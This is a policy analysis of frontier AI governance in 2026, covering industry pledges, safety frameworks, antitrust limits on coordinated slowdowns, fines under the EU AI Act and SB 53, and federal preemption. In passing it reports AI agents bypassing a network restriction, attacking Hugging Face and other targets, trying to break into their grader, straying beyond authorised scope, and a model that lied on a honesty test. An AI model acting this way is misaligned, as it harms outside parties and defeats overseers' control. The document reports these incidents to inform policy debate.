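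Trump's White House obtained promises of its own on 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

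- Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, including risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also keep the model from hacking or entering systems it should not reach.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
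- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The 2023 commitments had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them, so the auditor and the board committee are an improvement. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies making them and let the public verify the results. The Accord does not go that far. None of its four layers sets a test result at which a company must hold back a model, or limits how fast the company may advance. The auditor's findings go to the board, and no layer requires the company to publish them.

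The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism. A possible exception is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue companies for deceiving the public. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm adds that far more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and that companies outside the six signatories may not adopt the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which made promises in 2023, are not among the six.

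### Two attempts to keep score

The 2023 commitments included no test of whether a company had met them, so Wang and colleagues devised one. They divided the text into 30 excerpts, two to seven per commitment, and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving one if the company's own publications showed that it had done what the excerpt described and zero if not. They searched by hand and with an AI tool for material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

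The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, and companies that signed early tended to score higher than those that signed late. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17%, or about eight indicators met out of 48, and 11 of the 16 companies met none.

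A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent defences against theft might keep quiet about them to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models at all, so they may have few weights to protect. A one, meanwhile, rests on the company's own account of itself. The 17% therefore reflects how little the companies have told the public about their security, rather than how secure the weights are.

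The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. A large developer with a safety team and a habit of publishing might have scored well without making any promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they would not otherwise have done.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on newer evidence, up to 3 June 2026. In 2023 the institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause, so it has a position in the debate. It collected public material on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighing the indicators as they thought best. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

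Anthropic did best with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which includes a company's plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. No company got more than a D+ in that category.

The experts judged companies against their own standard of good practice, not against what each had promised, so a company that promised almost nothing could keep its word and still fail. The experts also chose their own weights, so outsiders cannot reconstruct a grade from the indicators. They addressed promises more directly in their written findings, which reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had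 made the pledge depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

### Contested readings, missed thresholds and rewritten rules

Gallagher describes four disputes between The Midas Project and developers, with the developers' replies. They differ in whether anyone clearly broke a rule.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. On Gallagher's reading of the company's Preparedness Framework, that class requires safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.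 Mowshowitz and another analyst, Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, it says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so it might never know when a model met that condition.

The dispute with Google concerned Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. An updated version, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation,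 and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on this new model from the start.

The timing suggests that but doesn't prove it. Google's first reply fails anyway if the mode counts as an update, because the commitment depends on how well a model performs, not on what lies underneath. If the second reply is true, Google kept its promise but published nothing to show it, which Wang and colleagues would have scored as zero.

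The facts are less open to interpretation in xAI's case. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller one in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. Under the new framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that such a model, which acts on computers with some independence, may be more dangerous if it deceives its users. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. The breach was easy to see because the threshold was an exact figure, which gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording. An exact threshold may also tempt developers to aim just below it.

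Anthropic changed its rule. The Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and Gallagher considers it the strongest such promise that any frontier developer had made. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. (Anthropic had by then written a separate, thinner document to satisfy California's new AI law.)

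Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. The argument is still serious, because staff have a strong motive to avoid a test result that they know will stop their company while its competitors carry on. Under a softer rule, they may test more honestly. But the same argument could be made against any burdensome rule that a company enforces against itself, and having someone else judge the results is another way to relieve the pressure.

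Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". His position was like that of a hunter in the stag hunt who won't stay at his post after the others have left. A developer in that position might sensibly promise to pause if its rivals do. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause on roughly those terms. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals would require several companies in the United States, China and elsewhere to stop together, and that neither company defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

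Changing a rule openly is more honest than breaking it in secret, but it is harder to remedy because the company remains in full compliance. An auditor could have caught xAI's 71.9% figure, but would have no breach to report at a company that follows its new, weaker rules.

### Restraint without a promise

Developers did hold back in 2026, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model between February and June. In October Amodei wrote that this had probably lost the company much of its several-month lead, according to a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In August, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had interrupted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models after an agent, an AI system that acts on its own, had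 bypassed a network restriction. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The company wanted time to protect its weights better and improve alignment, and would wait longer if those improvements fell short. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use that model in research meant to make later models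 more capable.

Senior employees of several leading labs also called for collective restraint. In a statement they signed in July 2026, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, including limits on the rate of progress that developers in democracies would agree among themselves. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

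These actions are hard to trace to the promises. Anthropic delayed its training run months after giving up its commitment to pause. Amodei said he made his September proposal because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of an incident in July. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He did not give a framework threshold as a reason. OpenAI's first pause followed the same incident, and its September pause followed another one.

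But incidents can't explain everything, since Anthropic had held Mythos back well before the Hugging Face attack. According to the Future of Life Institute, that model could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. The company seems to have acted on what it had learned about the model before any harm occurred. Internal tests also kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. The safety frameworks may deserve some credit because they helped make such testing routine, though the decisions went beyond what the frameworks strictly required. Government may also deserve some credit, since in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its release.

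Some critics see commercial motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Tech Trenches notes that the company announced the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and that it had kept releasing new products on schedule. The blog also questions whether outsiders could know that the delay happened, since only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when it is ready.

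In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blog Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. That legal risk made the claim more credible than a voluntary announcement would have been.

A company also seems willing to do much less alone than it thinks necessary. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic's self-imposed wait is less than a quarter of that, and Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. Amodei wrote in the same November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

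### Agreeing to slow down

Developers might be willing to slow down more if they could do it together, but American competition law is an obstacle, as Felstead had warned in June. Courts condemn an agreement between competitors without weighing its merits if its only real purpose is to limit competition (a "naked restraint"). They examine other agreements under the "rule of reason" to decide whether the effect on competition is harmful on balance. Six companies that shared warnings about a new kind of attack would probably be judged under the rule of reason, but if they agreed to postpone their next models by three months, they would risk having the agreement condemned as a naked restraint.

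The lawsuits started within a week of Amodei's September essay. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (as SpaceXAI) and Google in California, on behalf of paying customers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) summarises their case. The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. They say the companies made the agreement mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and his rivals publicly endorsed it, and they cite the employees' statement of July as an earlier sign of coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

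There seems to be little public evidence of an actual agreement. In his reply, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He named no date, model or limit. Agreeing that a slowdown would be good is different from agreeing to carry one out, though a court may want to know what the companies said to each other in private. Even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about the next meeting. The Accord's signatories are to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring's lawyers think may also raise competition concerns.

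Amodei had anticipated the problem in the essay, asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The companies apparently went on to ask for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes them asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

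Officials of both parties were sceptical of the request for an antitrust exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws were sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's competition division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give companies more room to coordinate than the debate over an exemption suggests.

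The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted competition experts in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted the authorities to issue guidance, for instance by answering quickly when companies ask whether a specific plan is lawful. One expert recalls in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

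Much of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of cooperation as one. Kanter is probably right about sharing test methods and warnings. The competition authorities said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern, and the same reasoning would apply to much of what AI developers might tell each other. But that statement did not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which pacing requires.

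Guidance may not be able to fill the gap. Another of the Chamber's experts doubts that an authority may excuse a loss of competition because it makes people safer. The expert cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the court rejected the defence. Developers who said that competition in AI had become too dangerous would be making a similar argument. If the ruling does block that argument, only Congress could create an exemption, and nearly all the experts distrusted it to write a good one. One of them would instead have the government regulate frontier AI in advance, in which case a company that slowed down would be obeying a statute and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

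## Legal duties and penalties for developers

Unlike a company's promise, a statute can impose a duty that the company can't drop when it becomes inconvenient, and can let somebody outside the company punish a breach. How much the duty changes what the company does then depends on how severe and how likely the punishment is.

### When a fine deters a breach

Suppose that a company gains G by breaking a rule, that the authorities punish such a breach with probability p, and that the fine is F. The breach costs the company pF on average. If the company cares only about money, the fine deters it when

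pF > G.

The probability p that a breach is punished is lower than the chance of detection, because an authority that discovers a breach may decide not to act or may lose in court. If it discovers half of all breaches and punishes a fifth of those, p is 10%, and the fine has to be more than ten times the gain to deter a breach.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety and the first of its kind in the United States, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A developer with yearly revenue of $47 billion takes in that much in about 11 minutes. The EU's AI Act has a far higher ceiling for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives it as 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

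In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft federal bill whose penalty ceiling falls between the other two. The maximum was $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The table applies all three ceilings to the $47 billion developer, assuming it would gain $50 million by skipping a required test.

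| | Largest fine | Time to earn it | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, one violation** | $1 million | 11 minutes | even certainty is too little |
| **Draft federal bill, one violation lasting 90 days** | $90 million | 17 hours | about 56% |
| **AI Act** | $1.41 billion | 11 days | about 3.5% |

Whether a fine deters a breach depends on how it compares with the developer's gain from that breach, rather than with its revenue. A developer gains little by reporting an incident two days late, so the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 may well be enough to prevent that. The sum is too small to deter a developer from releasing a model before the safeguards are ready, because it can gain much more by doing so. Under all three laws, the maximum fine also overstates the deterrent, because authorities may impose less and the company may pay years after it made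 the extra sales.

### Costs beyond the fine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. If the developer in the table earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, three months off the EU market would cost it $2.35 billion in sales, well above the largest fine. But European companies and hospitals that used the model would also lose access to it, so a developer may doubt that the Commission would take this step for anything less than a grave danger.

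An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, reduces the company's gain, G, rather than increasing the penalty. If a court halts a premature release in its first week, the company loses most of G, whereas it could pay a later fine out of the proceeds.

Liability makes a company compensate the people it harms, so it pays more when the damage is greater, whereas a fixed fine stays the same however many people the breach hurts. California's SB 53 is a negotiated-down version of an earlier bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue under SB 53, but the law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that private parties cannot enforce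 the law's other provisions.

A company that breaks the law can also lose customers and recruits, and an official finding is harder to dismiss than a campaigner's accusation. Many companies obey laws that they could profitably break, because their staff would object or their lawyers would refuse to sign off. A low fine is therefore a reason to doubt that companies will obey a law when a lot of money is at stake, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will carry out routine duties.

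### The AI Act, from duty to penalty

The AI Act's rules for developers concern general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of work. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that these providers must also monitor their models after release,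 report incidents and have outside experts test the models.

The requirement to reduce the risk of losing control of a model doesn't specify which tests engineers should run. A Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025 gives more detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter matters only to providers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the Code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods of proof.

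Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed the Code, along with 14 other companies on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused because it thought the Code would hold back innovation, and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Newswav, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). Google signed despite similar worries. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

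A company that refuses the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to prove its compliance by other means, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. Participation therefore matters less than it does for a pledge such as the White House Accord, which places no duty on companies that don't join.

Independent experts drafted the Code with input from industry and civil society. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Virkkunen recommending it to companies: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs". Companies know things about their models that officials don't, and they are more likely to sign a text they helped to shape. But they also have an interest in weak requirements. Having outside experts write the draft and letting campaigners object in public reduces the risk of weak requirements but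 doesn't remove it.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now take increasingly severe steps:

1. It asks a provider for documents and any other information needed to show compliance (Article 91 of the Act).
2. If the answers are insufficient, it evaluates the model itself (Article 92).
3. It orders the provider to correct a failure or reduce a risk.
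4. The Commission restricts the model, withdraws it or recalls it from the market.
5. The Commission fines the provider.

The AI Office took the first step in late August by sending companies two sets of requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training material nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Each request must warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. etailment reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments because it does not want to rely on answers alone.

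### A test case from the summer

The Commission's first serious case concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the intrusions by Anthropic's models into three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies a second round of questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

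Citing anonymous sources, Bloomberg reported in early December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not fined anyone under these rules or taken a frontier model off the market.

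The Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, whereas these were still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

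On that reading, a company learns only after a test has gone wrong whether the Act covered it. Bloomberg's sources describe a different argument, that the incidents may show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This fits the law's purpose better, because a company can assess the risk of an escape before one occurs. But it could also weaken the research exemption, since almost any laboratory accident could count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Act, however large its fines, does not cover the stage of development at which the summer's most alarming incidents happened.

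The case also shows how much p depends on the companies. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the two developers had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that Brussels lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A higher fine for failing to report would help with incidents that a developer hasn't noticed only if it also pushed the developer to watch its agents more closely.

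Even a publicly known breach may go unpunished for political reasons. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". European officials therefore have to weigh a fine against possible American trade retaliation, and a developer can take this into account when it estimates p. Before the new enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission to argue that the system's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. In a later open letter that Uuk describes, several groups asked EU leaders to back the full sequence of enforcement steps, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check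 what developers declare about computing power and test results.

### What the Omnibus postponed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or lending, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards and guidance that companies would need were not ready.

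Some evidence supports that explanation. One of the postponed duties requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on a draft form for these assessments. Companies cannot easily comply before the official form exists. But much of that preparation was the EU's responsibility, and the delay leaves people who receive unfair decisions from these systems without the postponed protections. Companies also have little reason to hurry, because a second delay would be easier to justify if the first produced no progress.

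The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, so frontier developers got no extra time before enforcement. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### Self-written rules with legal force

American states have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier models, but they let companies decide more of what their safety rules contain than the EU does. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and implement a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which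 takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

Companies were already writing frameworks voluntarily when lawmakers in both states made it unlawful to ignore them. xAI's coding model lied more often than the company's own framework allowed, but at the time nobody could penalise the company for this. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could seek a fine for the same breach, though only up to $1 million.

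SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A company that makes misleading statements in its disclosures may face civil liability, the law firm ZwillGen warns. Companies can redact trade secrets, but not so heavily that the disclosure becomes useless.

These duties may not have changed much at first. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law in November 2025 that the companies covered "are basically already doing these things". The law could still matter later by requiring companies to continue practices they would otherwise drop. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, since most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to run different safety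 practices elsewhere.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The deterrence condition therefore has a low probability of detection (p) as well as a low penalty (F).

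The more basic weakness is that a company can choose what to promise. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. The framework had legal force but was vague. Gallagher writes that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it was so easy to satisfy.

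Gallagher concludes that Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, treated the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments. But a company that meant to keep all its promises might have done the same. If it expects to miss one in ten of its commitments each year through haste or error, it should expect four violations a year if the legally binding document contains 40 commitments but only one if it contains ten, so its lawyers will recommend ten. The law penalises broken promises, which also discourages companies from making them, so compliance can improve while the promises get weaker.

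Putting the detailed policy into the binding document would not have fixed this by itself. Gallagher points out that current laws do not stop a developer from weakening its framework once it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, as it did in Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, and then complied with the revised version.

### The case for leaving the content open

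Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in Trump's White House, sees SB 53's non-prescriptive approach as arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should lead. A detailed rule can do harm if it is wrong. Developers may have to spend their safety budget on a test that is no longer informative, and officials may take a pass as proof of safety. If each company writes its own framework, companies can try competing methods, and a legislature can later adopt the one that works.

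Brookings reports a worry that companies will stay just below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations or arrange their business to avoid its revenue limit. A fixed computing threshold also becomes a less reliable measure of danger as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power.

Modest duties may also be easier to enact. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Lawmakers who insisted on strict standards might have passed no law.

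Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write technical standards, but she doesn't think this means each company should write its own. She points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts sets the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. No such institution yet exists for frontier AI.

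Ball's argument is stronger for tests and safeguards, which may be out of date within months, than for the duties around them. A law could leave the choice of tests open but require every framework to state the point at which the company will hold a model back, and require notice before the company weakens that point. The EU's Code attempts something in between, since outsiders drafted a common text that companies apply to their own models.

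### When a broken promise is deception

Even without a specific AI statute, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to act when a company breaks a promise. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

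The simplest case of misleading customers is a false claim about present practice, such as a developer saying that an outside laboratory tests every model before release when none does. A promise is harder to judge, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind. In privacy cases, the FTC has often treated a published policy as a description of what the company does, so a company that departs from its policy while still displaying it is misleading customers.

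On that approach, xAI's release of a model above its own limit might have been deceptive, because xAI had told the public in its framework that it would not deploy such a model. The company could answer that the limit did not cover coding models, or that people do not choose coding tools by their scores on a test of lying. A claim against Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause would be weak, since it announced the change. A company that says only that it "aims" to test its models can hardly mislead anyone, because it has claimed so little. Like SB 53, deception law therefore gives companies a reason to use vague wording.

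The FTC usually responds to a first deception by ordering the company to stop. The order commonly lasts 20 years and may require the company to keep records or submit to outside assessments. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not recover customers' money through its quickest route to a court injunction, although a slower route remains for dishonest or fraudulent conduct. Breaking an order brings fines. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC found it had violated a 2012 privacy order. F is therefore close to zero for the first breach but can be very large for the second.

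That could matter for the White House Accord. A signatory that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor would risk an FTC order, which would be binding even though the Accord was not. But the FTC decides whether to bring a case, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", a group charged with keeping America ahead in AI. Crowell & Moring note that state attorneys general, the federal securities regulator and private plaintiffs are also investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively, so a company can't count on the FTC's restraint to protect it.

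### Federal preemption of state laws

Developers also have to guess whether the state laws will last. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and since then the Trump administration has tried to achieve something similar without a statute.

Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group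 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports these moves and that Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The administration has therefore not preempted a state AI law, though a lawsuit may have helped to weaken Colorado's.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 with the frontier safety rules from their June draft. It would require developers of the largest models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. In return, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said the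 bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

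Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argued for one national standard at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He said that differing state rules impose especially heavy costs on small businesses, and that some may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

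The argument about small businesses is reasonable for laws on how companies use AI, which can apply to any shop or clinic. It is much weaker against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers can afford to file similar reports in three states, and their costs would rise mainly if the states' requirements began to conflict.

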